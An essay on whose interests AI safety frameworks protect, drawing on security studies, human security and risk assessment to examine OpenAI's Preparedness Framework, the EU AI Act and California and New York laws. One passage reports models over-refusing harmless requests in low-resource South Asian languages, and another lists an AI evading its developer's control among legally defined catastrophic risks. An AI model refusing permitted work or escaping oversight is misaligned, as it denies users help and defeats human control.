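# Whose security and harms AI safety frameworks are designed to protect

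## What AI safety frameworks are and how to ask whom they protect

AI safety frameworks are the documents and institutions that set out which harms from artificial intelligence someone has to prevent, and how. They include company policies, laws, government testing bodies and international agreements. Most now in use date from 2023 or later, and many deal mainly with large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Framework writers have to decide whose losses count, and they often do so without discussing it, through a definition or a choice of tests. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions". The definition doesn't rank these three. Companies and states are both institutions, and what protects either of them may do little for an individual such as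 a hospital patient.

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in English, finds no dangerous answers and releases it. A woman in Lagos then asks about a medicine in Yoruba, a language nobody tested, and gets an answer that would harm her if she followed it. The tests protected English-speaking users and the developer, which can show regulators a clean record, but they didn't protect her. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a gap of this sort. A small open model from Meta gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. These figures are rough because another model labelled the answers and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

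### Four kinds of framework

Developers write safety policies for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, lists dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI applies these rules itself and can change them.

Laws bind a company whether or not it agrees. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

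Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain set one up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff can find and report dangerous flaws, but they have no legal power to stop a model's release.

International efforts include expert panels and agreements between governments. The best-known product of such a panel is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report is not binding, but it influences what officials think AI safety covers. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reports of this type often present safety as managing the full range of risks from advanced AI.

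These bodies rely on one another. An institute usually needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and legislators have taken ideas from company policies. One body's decision about whose losses count can therefore reappear in a text with a quite different purpose.

### The referent object

In security studies, the branch of international relations that deals with war, defence and other large dangers, the *referent object* is the thing that a policy sets out to keep safe. This vocabulary applies fairly easily to AI. *Meaning of security* notes that the Oxford English Dictionary treats "safety" and freedom from danger as the same idea, and that definitions of security rest on both. AI engineers often use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for attacks, but in both cases one can ask who might be harmed.

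Barry Buzan, a professor at the London School of Economics, uses the term throughout his work. His book *People, States & Fear* (1983, revised 1991) distinguishes individual, national and international security. It gives the national level special weight because states control many of the conditions on which security at the other two levels depends. *Peace, Power, and Security* (Buzan, 1984) calls individuals the "ultimate depository of insecurity", since every danger ends with someone getting hurt or living in fear. But individuals have little power, so they pool their insecurities in larger organisations such as banks, insurers, cooperatives and states. Those organisations then become actors in their own right, and their behaviour is no longer simply the sum of what their members want.

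That last step matters a good deal for AI. According to Buzan and Hansen's *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009), Cold War strategists made the state their referent object because they saw a secure state as the best means of protecting everything else. Whether securing the state did protect everything else became one of the field's long-running disputes. McSweeney's *Identity and security* traces how Buzan first gave primacy to the state and later joined in abandoning that position.

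*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, uses a looser definition. A referent object is now anything that people see as facing a threat to its existence and that has a legitimate claim to survive. The book distinguishes it from the actors who call for its protection (the theory of how such calls succeed is known as *securitisation*) and from actors who affect the outcome in some other way, such as a polluting company in environmental politics. An AI developer can fill all three roles at once. It builds the system that may do harm, warns the public about it on humanity's behalf, and has a safety policy that protects its own trade secrets, among other things.

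### Baldwin's seven questions

Naming a referent object is only a start. In *The concept of security*, David Baldwin (1997) complained that scholars were presenting disputes about what governments should protect as disputes about what the word "security" means. He revised Arnold Wolfers's older definition, "the absence of threats to acquired values", to a low probability of damage to those values. He made the change because a good building code makes people more secure without making earthquakes less likely.

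From there he set out seven questions. Two of them, security for whom and security for which values, define what security means in a given case. Physical safety, income, autonomy and peace of mind are possible values, and a policy can protect one while weakening another. The other five questions make it possible to compare policies: how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost, and over what period?

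Baldwin argues that absolute security is out of reach, so anyone who refuses to say how much is enough has only hidden the decision. He adds that writers often imply that what security requires giving up does not matter, by leaving it out. The time period can also reverse the advice. A fierce dog and a high fence may keep the neighbours out this year, but over twenty years it may be wiser to befriend them. The size of a danger does not determine how much attention it gets. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, Buzan said that an asteroid is more likely than an air crash to kill a given person, but that no country had made asteroids a security emergency.

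Baldwin also disagreed with Buzan about whether one can choose a referent object without considering what would make it secure. Buzan thought not, because the security of individuals, states and the international system is interdependent. Baldwin replied that this confuses defining whose security is meant with finding out what produces it. In his view, one should first specify whom to protect, then investigate whether protecting the state, or anything else, achieves that. Baldwin's order suits the study of AI safety frameworks better, because it treats the claim that a policy protects everyone as something to test against evidence.

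The table applies the seven questions to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| For whom? | People in general, in large numbers; no country, language or group in particular |
| Which values? | Life, freedom from grave injury, and economic assets |
| How much? | Enough safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
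| From what threats? | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement |
| By what means? | Capability tests, safeguards against misuse and protection of the model against theft; company leaders decide after internal advice |
| At what cost? | No overall estimate; the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
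| Over what period? | Mainly harm that strikes suddenly or that nobody can undo |

These answers do not cover the woman in Lagos. Bad medical advice hurts people one at a time, and a wrong dose is neither a weapon nor a cyberattack. OpenAI has other policies and tests for everyday use, but the Preparedness Framework does not cover this kind of harm. A reader who took "severe harm" in its ordinary sense would not guess that.

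### Who benefits, and who pays

A framework might protect any of three obvious groups. *Developers* can lose money, reputation and the secrets of their models. *Great powers*, the few states with the most military and technological power, can lose a strategic lead or the use of their infrastructure. *Affected populations* are the people who bear the consequences of an AI system, whether or not they use, buy or regulate it. A welfare claimant whose file an algorithm rejects belongs to this group even if she has never used a computer.

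Frameworks often name a fourth candidate, humanity as a whole. This is reasonable for a threat like an engineered pandemic, which would cross borders and might well kill the most people where hospitals are scarce. If a developer's tests prevent one, a villager who has never heard of the company gains at least as much as its shareholders do. But the phrase doesn't fit every danger. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of terrorism, which politicians call a global threat even though it does not concern everyone around the world equally. A chatbot that works well in some languages and badly in others also affects people unequally.

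It helps to distinguish three parties. The *stated beneficiary* is whoever the framework's text names, and the *practical beneficiary* is whoever becomes safer when people apply it. A third party may be left worse off. These can be different groups even when everyone acts in good faith.

A safety framework can aim to protect the public by protecting an intermediary, such as the developer. Guarding a model against theft counts as public safety because a thief could remove the safeguards and put the model to dangerous use. That argument is often sound, but guarding the model also protects the developer's investment, whether or not it makes the public safer. The Cold War case for securing the state had the same structure, since the state was certain to gain while any gain for citizens depended on how the state behaved.

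Testing is another source of divergence. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) holds that safety must centre on human lives, the environment and critical assets, and that engineers can only assess it in a particular context. It accuses AI laboratories of replacing such assessments with broad capability tests as they seek to place their models in defence systems. The technical point does not depend on the paper's account of the laboratories' aims, which is open to doubt. A model's general score does not show whether a hospital in a given district can safely rely on it. Yet a developer that publishes the score has met its own standard and immediately gains permission to sell the model.

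The harm that safeguards cause is harder to see. LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* notes that some people administer security while others receive it. Its example is the surveillance of Muslim communities in the name of counter-terrorism, which was meant to protect the public but made part of it less secure. AI safeguards can have a milder effect of this kind. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refuse harmless requests too often in scripts with little training data. Speakers of those languages lose useful answers, and they may have had no say in how cautious the models should be.

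Baldwin's account of security can help in judging whether such a trade is worth making. He argues that security is like gold or water in that the more of it people have, the less they gain from a little extra. If he is right, one more round of tests for users who already have good protection may be worth less than a first round for users who have none. The same reasoning can also favor more work on a danger such as a pandemic, against which everyone may have little protection.

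### Why the same failure does different damage

A framework that counted every person equally could still misjudge harm if it assessed only the model. Disaster researchers divide risk into three parts. The *hazard* is the event that can do damage, such as a flood or, with AI, a wrong answer. *Exposure* is the number of people and the amount of property in its path. *Vulnerability* is how badly people suffer when it reaches them, which depends on things like income, health and whether anyone nearby can correct the mistake.

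The expected number of injuries is roughly the failure rate times the number of answers people receive times the share of wrong answers nobody catches. In an invented example, a model recommends a harmful dose once in 10,000 answers. People in a city ask it a million questions a year and get 100 wrong answers. Pharmacists catch 95 of them, so five people are harmed. People in a rural district ask 200,000 questions a year and get 20 wrong answers, but there is someone to catch only half of them, so ten people are harmed. The district has twice as many injuries as the city even though its residents ask a fifth as many questions. If the model also fails three times as often in the district's language, the number of injuries there rises to 30.

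Real services already operate under conditions like the district's. *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (Bouscaren, 2026) describes a chatbot in Kenya that aims to reduce deaths in childbirth by answering questions about pregnancy and newborn babies for people who have no search engine at hand. Users who lack other sources cannot easily check a wrong answer, which makes it more dangerous. They also benefit more from a right answer, so a developer that withdrew the service out of caution could do harm too.

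A safer model can remove some of the risk. On the tests in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across all four languages sampled, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across the four. The hazard to users therefore depends partly on which model a clinic or telephone service can afford. The rest of the risk calls for measures closer to Baldwin's building code, such as a nurse who reviews the answers, a number to ring, or a warning in the right language. Much of Buzan's *People, states and fear* concerns how threats and vulnerabilities interact and what happens when policy overemphasises one of them. With AI, a developer that considers only the model will overlook the district where nobody catches the errors, while a government may end up blaming the clinic for a fault in the product if it considers only local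 conditions.

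## Human security: people rather than states as the thing protected

Human security is the view that security should be judged by the safety of people's lives and livelihoods, and that people can be insecure even in a state with strong borders. It makes the individual person the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. It also gives anyone judging an AI system a list of ways a person's life can go wrong. Scholars and diplomats have argued for thirty years about whether that list is useful.

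### The 1994 report and its seven components

The term "human security" entered wide use through the 1994 Human Development Report, which a team under the economist Mahbub ul Haq wrote for the United Nations Development Programme. Writing just after the Cold War, Haq's team argued that governments had long understood security as the defence of territory or the avoidance of nuclear war, while most people worried about food, jobs, crime and the police. They defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden disruptions of daily life. They distinguished it from human development, which widens people's choices, because human security means people can be fairly confident of keeping the choices they have.

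The team sorted the threats into seven categories. Economic security is an assured basic income, from work or, failing that, from public funds. Food security is the ability to obtain food. Health security is protection from disease and access to care, and environmental security is protection from dirty water, pollution and natural disasters. Personal security is freedom from physical violence by the state, an invading army, a gang or a husband. GDRC's *Human Security*, a short summary of the seven categories, gives examples of the last two. Community security includes the protection of cultures, languages and indigenous peoples, and political security includes freedom from censorship, political detention and disappearance.

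The food category best shows the effect of focusing on people rather than states. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although the province had 9% more grain per head than two years before. Wartime spending had pushed up prices, and farm labourers could no longer afford food. An official who watched only the total supply would have seen no danger. The 1994 report therefore judges food security by whether people can get food. The same approach suits AI, because a system with a good average score can still fail particular people every time. Similarly, Africa had 15% of the world's recorded disasters between 1967 and 1991 but 60% of the deaths, because poor countries were less able to cope.

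Haq's team was less careful about rare and very large dangers. They wrote that people had always exaggerated the prospect of nuclear suicide, and that global poverty was the real and persistent threat. The first half doesn't follow from their own definition, since a nuclear war would disrupt daily life about as suddenly as anything imaginable. Anyone who applies the concept to AI can use the definition without accepting that judgement.

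### Freedom from fear and freedom from want

In 1945 the American secretary of state told his government that peace needed victory on two fronts, freedom from fear and freedom from want. Haq's team wanted both, but many who took up the idea after 1994 chose between them. The narrow reading, freedom from fear, covers violence and grave abuses of rights. Canada's government favoured it and in 1999 helped set up the Human Security Network, whose members also included Norway, Chile, Jordan, Mali and Thailand, according to *Human Security: Defining the Elephant and Imagining Its Tasks*. The broad reading, which Japan preferred, adds hunger, disease and poverty.

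Supporters of the narrow reading say it gives governments a job they can do. Supporters of the broad one reply that hunger, disease and natural disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. An AI policy based on the narrow reading would cover a targeting system that mistakes a school for a barracks, but not a welfare system that wrongly cuts off a family's food.

The broad reading of human security can include the military. A chapter from the Global Governance Forum (2024) argues for moving money from armies, and especially from nuclear weapons, to health, the environment and development, while keeping the military, in a changed role, as one part of human security work.

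In September 2012, governments agreed on an official meaning of human security in UN General Assembly resolution 66/290, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit*. They adopted the broad reading, which includes both freedom from fear and freedom from want, but tied the concept closely to the state. They agreed that human security does not replace state security, involves no force or coercion, respects non-interference in domestic affairs and creates no new legal obligations. Governments keep the main responsibility for their citizens, and outsiders help when a government asks. Even projects financed by the UN's human security fund need the consent of the state concerned.

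The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, as UN News (2012) reported. Consensus was easy to reach because the resolution placed no new obligations on governments. It gives the least help to people endangered by their own government, even though Haq's list included repression from the start.

### Objections, and Owen's threshold

The best-known critic, the political scientist Roland Paris, called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" in *Human Security* (2001). He objected that the concept does not help officials choose between competing goals. He suggested keeping the phrase as a name for a branch of research.

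The seven categories support his criticism. Personal security alone, as Haq's team described it, covers threats ranging from torture and war to suicide and drug use. A minister with one budget can learn from the list that all of these matter, but not how to choose among them. One can answer that "national security" can be stretched just as far, and Baldwin's complaint that writers leave such terms unspecified applies to both. That is a fair answer to a professor of strategy, but it doesn't help the minister divide her budget.

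The Canadian scholar Taylor Owen gave a better reply in *Security Dialogue* in 2004. He proposed including threats based on their severity rather than their type. He defined human security as the protection of the vital core of every human life from critical and pervasive threats to the environment, the economy, food, health, personal safety or politics. He left out community security. Much of his wording came from the Commission on Human Security, chaired by Sadako Ogata, a former head of the UN refugee agency, and the economist Amartya Sen. According to UNDP's *Human Security in the Digital Context* (2025), the commission's 2003 report included the phrase "critical and pervasive threats" and described survival, livelihood and dignity as building blocks.

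Under Owen's rule, a threat counts if it is severe enough, whatever its cause. A flood that drowns a district counts on the same terms as an epidemic or a militia, while one that only wets some cellars does not. The list of threats can therefore differ between countries and change from year to year. This answers about half of Paris's objection, because the minister can now strike out most of her list. But the definition doesn't rank the threats that remain, and it sets no numerical threshold for severity. Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice gives them a good deal of power over whose losses count. Some AI frameworks do set a number, in deaths or dollars.

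An *Editor's Note* on human security describes another criticism, made mainly outside the West, that the concept gives rich countries a pretext to interfere in poor ones. The criticism had some basis, because early advocates held that outsiders have duties to people whose own governments fail to protect them. That view is close to the responsibility to protect, the doctrine behind international action against mass atrocities, and it also suits anyone who wants to label a country a failed state. Resolution 66/290 was largely a response to this worry. UN News reported that Jordan's delegate, who introduced the text, told the General Assembly that human security and the responsibility to protect were distinct.

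A powerful state can still use the phrase as it likes, but doing so now contradicts a text it joined in adopting. The drawback is that governments give the consent. If a ministry accepts a foreign-built AI system for its refugee camps, the resolution's conditions are met even if no refugee had a say.

Another worry is what human security means by "the individual". In a 2004 essay, Buzan dismissed the concept as reductionist and idealistic. He had in mind the individual Thomas Hobbes described, who needs a state for protection from other people. Haq's team meant a member of humanity, who has the same dignity as everyone else and whose safety depends partly on other people's safety. Both sides use the term as though its meaning were obvious. Some critical scholars conclude that law and politics constructed the individual as a category, much as they constructed the nation.

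Anyone who designs a welfare database has to decide whether to count households or individuals. The 1994 report notes that women are often the last to eat, so a database that counts households may record a successful delivery to a family in which the mother goes hungry. One that counts registered persons leaves out anyone without papers. The critics are right that the category is man-made, but that doesn't mean we should abandon it, because the hungry mother is easier to find in a system that counts persons than in one that counts households.

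### Attempts to apply the concept to AI

Early writing on AI and human security treated AI mainly as a help. Chatham House (2017), the London foreign-policy institute, saw promise in using sensor data and better algorithms to predict and prevent human insecurity. Writing from the following year was more guarded. ICT4Peace Foundation's *Digital Human Security 2020* (2018) questioned whether traditional national security methods could protect individuals' rights, data and privacy online. *Digital Security’s Place in Human Security*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly argues for looking beyond attacks on state systems to the digital systems behind food, water and energy.

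The fullest treatment is UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022). The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age in which human activity is the main force changing the planet. UNDP estimated that six in seven people felt insecure before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the feeling had grown in most countries with data, including some of the richest. These estimates don't measure how likely people are to come to harm, though. UNDP also added solidarity to the two older strategies, protection and empowerment, arguing that people now depend on one another across borders for their safety.

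One chapter covers digital technology and compares how well regions can defend themselves online. In 2020, organisations typically needed 17 days to detect a cyberattack in the Americas and 76 in the Asia-Pacific region. Sub-Saharan Africa had 799 secure servers per million people, against a world average of 11,516. UNDP reports that almost all collections of eye-disease images come from patients in China, Europe and North America, so diagnostic AI may work less well for people elsewhere. It also reports that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and with people who are not white, and that American police have wrongly charged Black people as a result. UNDP lists benefits too, such as precise weather forecasts for small farmers in Africa and Asia. The chapter came out some months before ChatGPT and covers systems that sort, score and recommend, which are still the systems most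 likely to decide whether someone gets a loan or a ration.

In *AI For Human Security*, Corrigan (2024) chose the narrow reading because freedom from want was too large for a short brief and other writers had already covered AI in health and farming. She looked instead at war, humanitarian crises, human rights and atrocities. Most of her examples are tools for aid agencies, such as the UN refugee agency's Project Jetson, which predicts where people will flee. But she also discusses the Gospel, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza. Its defenders claim that it reduces civilian deaths, while critics say that there is no evidence of this and that the system helps to justify bombing. Corrigan thinks AI should support human decisions, not replace them.

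UNDP's October 2025 note proposes open-source software as a remedy because communities can inspect it and adapt it to their needs. One such system keeps medical records for more than 22 million patients in over 80 countries. The proposal depends on people who can adapt the software, and UNDP acknowledges that skilled programmers often leave poorer countries.

### A compulsory biometric identity scheme

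A government could make every resident register fingerprints and a photograph, then require a scan for rations, wages, treatment and travel. States have various reasons to build such systems. The Global Center notes that UN Security Council resolution 2396 required states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists. Corrigan says aid agencies use face recognition to manage services in refugee camps.

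The software turns each scan into a set of numbers and calculates how similar they are to the numbers stored at registration. Officials have to choose the lowest similarity score that counts as a match. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but turns away more rightful claimants, so their choice determines whether mistakes mostly harm the treasury or claimants.

The table goes through the seven components for this invented scheme.

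| Component | What could go wrong | For whom | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | The pay office cannot match a fingerprint and withholds wages | Manual workers with worn fingertips, older people | Failed scans by age and occupation, set against unpaid wages |
| Food | A ration shop turns a family away | Households with no savings or stored grain | Uncollected rations, followed by home visits to see who ate |
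| Health | A clinic refuses care or opens another patient's record | Women in labour, people on long-term medicines | Audits of records, missed treatment, deaths after a refusal |
| Environmental | A flood cuts the power, and relief stops because nobody can scan | Displaced people, remote villages | Days between the flood and the first aid, with and without scanning |
| Personal | Police arrest the wrong person after a false match | Groups whose faces the software confuses most | False matches by group, arrests that courts later overturn |
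| Community | Officials fail to register a minority, or record its names wrongly | Nomadic, indigenous and stateless people | Registration rates by group, compared with an independent count |
| Political | The government uses scans to follow its critics | Journalists, organisers, protesters | Logs of who searched for whom, testimony, court files |

The evidence column is the hardest to fill in, because a supplier's accuracy figure doesn't show whether the same people are rejected every month. Suppose ten million people collect rations each month and the scanner wrongly rejects 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If the failures are random, only about ten people will miss three particular months in a row. If the scanner rejects the same 100,000 people every time because their fingertips are worn, all of them will miss all three. The supplier can truthfully report 99% accuracy in both cases. An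 auditor has to follow named people over time to tell the cases apart, and also find out whether the shop had another way to serve them.

A harm meets Owen's threshold if it is critical, meaning it reaches the vital core of a life, and pervasive, meaning it is widespread or keeps recurring. Loss of food easily meets the threshold when the same families lose it month after month. It is less clear when the failures are random, because most families lose one ration and many can borrow from a neighbour. Routine refusal of medical care by clinics meets the threshold, as does flood relief that arrives days late. Lost wages meet it only where the household has nothing else to live on.

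Wrongful arrest is critical for the prisoner, but on a strict reading of Owen's definition it is not pervasive if it happens to forty people a year in a large country. Political surveillance meets the definition once it leads to widespread detention or torture. If it makes people stop criticising the government, that effect may never meet the definition, although it is pervasive and makes every other fault of the scheme harder to report. Owen's list has no separate category for harms to communities. Excluding a minority from registration still counts because its members lose food and medicine, but recording their names wrongly does not.

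A fair test must also count the harm that the scheme prevents. Dishonest officials may have been drawing rations in the names of dead people, and the scan may return that food to the living. Someone who never had papers may now be able to open a bank account. Estonia shows that a national identity system can have strong protections. According to UNDP, the 1992 constitution gave people the right to see the data that the government holds about them, officials may ask for a piece of information only once, and logs record every use of it. Cyberattacks in 2007 did not expose citizens' personal data. Estonia is small and built its system around an identity code and a card, so its success is weak evidence of how fingerprint scanners would work in a poor rural district. However, the access logs and the right to see one's own data would be worth copying anywhere.

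### How a human-rights approach differs

Human-rights law would cover some of the harms that Owen's threshold leaves out. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, want AI researchers to focus less on the biases of machines and more on the people those machines harm and the rights at stake. They describe human rights as moral claims, as a body of law and as a social movement. They draw on the philosopher Henry Shue, who holds that someone with a right can demand that society guarantee it against standard threats. This seems close to human security, but the two approaches differ on who owes the guarantee and what counts as breaking it.

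Rights impose duties, first on states but also on individuals. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 give companies a responsibility to find, prevent and reduce the risks that their products pose to people's rights, though this is weaker than a state's legal duty because the Principles are not a treaty. A claimant wronged by the identity scheme can therefore name the ministry as responsible, and can ask whether the supplier ever tested its scanner on people like her. Resolution 66/290 gives her no duty-holder to name, because human security adds no legal obligations.

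A breach of rights can also be small. An official who looks up a neighbour's movements out of curiosity may violate her privacy even if she never finds out and loses nothing. A prisoner can bring a case over a single wrongful arrest without proving that it happened to thousands of others. Human security, on Owen's definition, deals with conditions that endanger many people, so it needs statistics. It is therefore more useful than rights to a minister deciding how to spend a limited budget, but much less useful to a lawyer representing a client.

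Some critics call human rights a Western export or a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western states have at times used rights language for their own ends, but reply that anti-colonial movements used it too, and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions that enforce rights. They also concede that rights may not capture every collective good, and claim only that respecting rights is necessary for ethical AI. Defenders of human security have a weaker reply to such criticism, because that concept won general agreement only after governments removed its obligations.

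But a rights lawyer would struggle to find a culprit for some losses. In the identity scheme, the scanner may meet its specification, the ministry may follow the law, and anyone the scanner rejects may be able to apply by hand at an office in the district town. If rain then washes out the road and nobody from the hill villages can reach the office for six weeks, families there will still go hungry, and a human security assessment would count them.

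## How a risk assessment decides whose losses count

Most AI safety frameworks use risk assessment, and few use human rights or human security as a working method. In a risk assessment, engineers, insurers and regulators estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then compare the result with a limit. Whether the families in the hill villages appear in that result depends on what the assessor decides before estimating anything: whose objectives matter, which population to look at, which kinds of harm to include, what counts as one event, and how large an event must be before anyone has to act.

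### The arithmetic

In its simplest form, the result is an expected loss, meaning the average loss if the same situation arose many times:

expected loss = the sum, over all groups g and harms h, of w(g) × p(h) × s(h,g)

Here p(h) is the probability that a harm occurs in a given period, and s(h,g) is the damage it would do to group g. The weight w(g) is how much the assessor counts that group's losses. Very few frameworks state their weights, but a group outside an assessment's scope has a weight of zero, because its losses are left out of the sum however large.

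Two assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about what to fix first, because they count different people's losses. In an invented example, a model has one chance in 10,000 of helping someone start an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people in the developer's own country and 900,000 elsewhere. That makes 10 expected deaths at home and 90 abroad. The same model also gives bad medical advice, which kills five people a year at home and 200 abroad. If everyone counts equally, the advice is the bigger problem, with 205 expected deaths against 100, but if only the home country counts, the epidemic is bigger, with 10 against five.

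Missing data can have the same effect as a zero weight. If nobody in a district records why patients died, an assessor may enter zero deaths from bad advice there, and s(h,g) becomes zero even though the framework includes the people who live there.

### Whose objectives

The most widely used general standard is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2018 edition defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". What counts as a risk therefore depends on whose objectives are considered, and in practice these are usually the objectives of the organisation that carries out the assessment.

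An insurer might use a chatbot to cut the cost of handling claims. If the chatbot wrongly rejects valid claims and the customers sue, the lawsuits threaten that objective. If the customers give up instead, the errors save the insurer money, and on a narrow reading of the definition of risk they barely count as one. ISO advises organisations to consult the people their decisions affect, and an insurer can make fair treatment one of its objectives, but the insurer decides whether the assessment includes the claimants' losses.

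The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the ISO approach for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. Risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and harm can fall on people, organisations or ecosystems. "People" includes individuals, communities and whole societies, while "ecosystems" includes supply chains and the financial system as well as the natural environment. The assessment therefore covers the rejected claimants whether or not the insurer cares about them, which is a clear improvement on the ISO approach. However, NIST doesn't say how to weigh a person's loss against an organisation's, and it leaves each user to decide how much risk to tolerate. A company could follow the guide conscientiously and still spend most of its effort protecting its own reputation, which NIST lists among the things that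 can be harmed.

The guide has some influence on developers. OpenAI cites the guide as a source for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe.

### Which population

The European Union's AI Act defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without mentioning who suffers it. Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, gives a narrower definition of "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk must come from these models' high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale among the companies that build on them. The market impact can result from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society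 as a whole.

Read literally, this makes damage to health relevant because of its effect on the EU market. If a model gave dangerous advice only in Yoruba, and only people in Nigeria followed it, the damage could be severe without counting as a systemic risk. The Act's opening article supports this reading. It describes the purpose as protection against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union" (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

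The definition of systemic risk could be read more generously. Recital 110, part of the explanatory preamble to the European Union's AI Act, lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, and discriminatory content as examples of systemic risk, without specifying where they must happen. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves, so Nigerians would need a judge willing to read the definition that way.

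People outside Europe may still benefit in practice. Developers rarely train a separate model for each continent, so a safeguard that satisfies European regulators can also protect a user in Lagos. It will mainly protect against dangers that Europeans share, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, and much less against faults that appear only in languages or clinics that European regulators never examine.

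California's legislators drew the boundary differently. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The definition of that term, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions deaths and injuries but no territory, even though the bill's opening findings refer to benefits "for Californians".

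The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the victims are. Since a large developer is unlikely to give up New York's customers, this condition probably excludes few of the models that matter.

### Which harms

Two American texts from before SB 53 define safety very differently. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document from 2022, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The Blueprint dealt with ordinary use and called for narrow use of personal data, audits by independent institutions, and protection against discrimination and other unintended harm. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses, and set the financial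 threshold for some of these harms at $500 million (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

As Wang points out, a model could satisfy either text and fail the other. A hiring system that rejects women would cause no mass casualties, and a model that treats every applicant fairly might still help someone attack a power grid. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. That helps to build coalitions, but it also lets a government announce progress on safety to people who had different dangers in mind. Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked the British AI summit of 2023 whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

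Neither the Blueprint nor SB 53 covers the woman in Lagos who receives a wrong dose. The Blueprint protected individuals, but only in the United States, since its subtitle refers to automated systems that work for the American people. SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed bill, covers people anywhere, but only when a single event could hurt many of them.

SB 53 also restricts the causes of harm. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model does one of the following:

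- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The legislators excluded lawful federal government activity and information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The definition rules out many cases regardless of how many people die. Suppose a hospital's dosing software, built on a frontier model, makes an ordinary error and kills 60 patients in one night. The death toll is high enough, but the case would probably fall outside the definition because a doctor who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence but not of murder or assault.

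OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrows its list of dangers in another way. The company tracks a danger most closely only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. The company must also be able to build tests that follow the danger closely. These rules direct effort to what AI adds, which is sensible for a developer with limited staff. Old harms, such as bad medical advice, get less attention unless AI causes them on a new scale or at a new cost. Harms that are hard to test for go into a research category at best.

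### The thresholds

The table gives the severity thresholds in the current texts of the two state laws and of OpenAI's main safety policy.

| Framework | People | Money | What counts as one event | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident with one of the listed causes | In force since January 2026 |
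| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property; lost share value does not count | A single incident with one of the same causes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No single-incident rule, but people must feel the harm at once or have no feasible remedy | Dated April 2025; under revision in August 2026 |

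The dates for the state laws come from two articles titled *New York RAISE Act*, one in The Paypers and one in the National Law Review. The Paypers adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time as New York's and requires independent audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI's figures may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattack skills.

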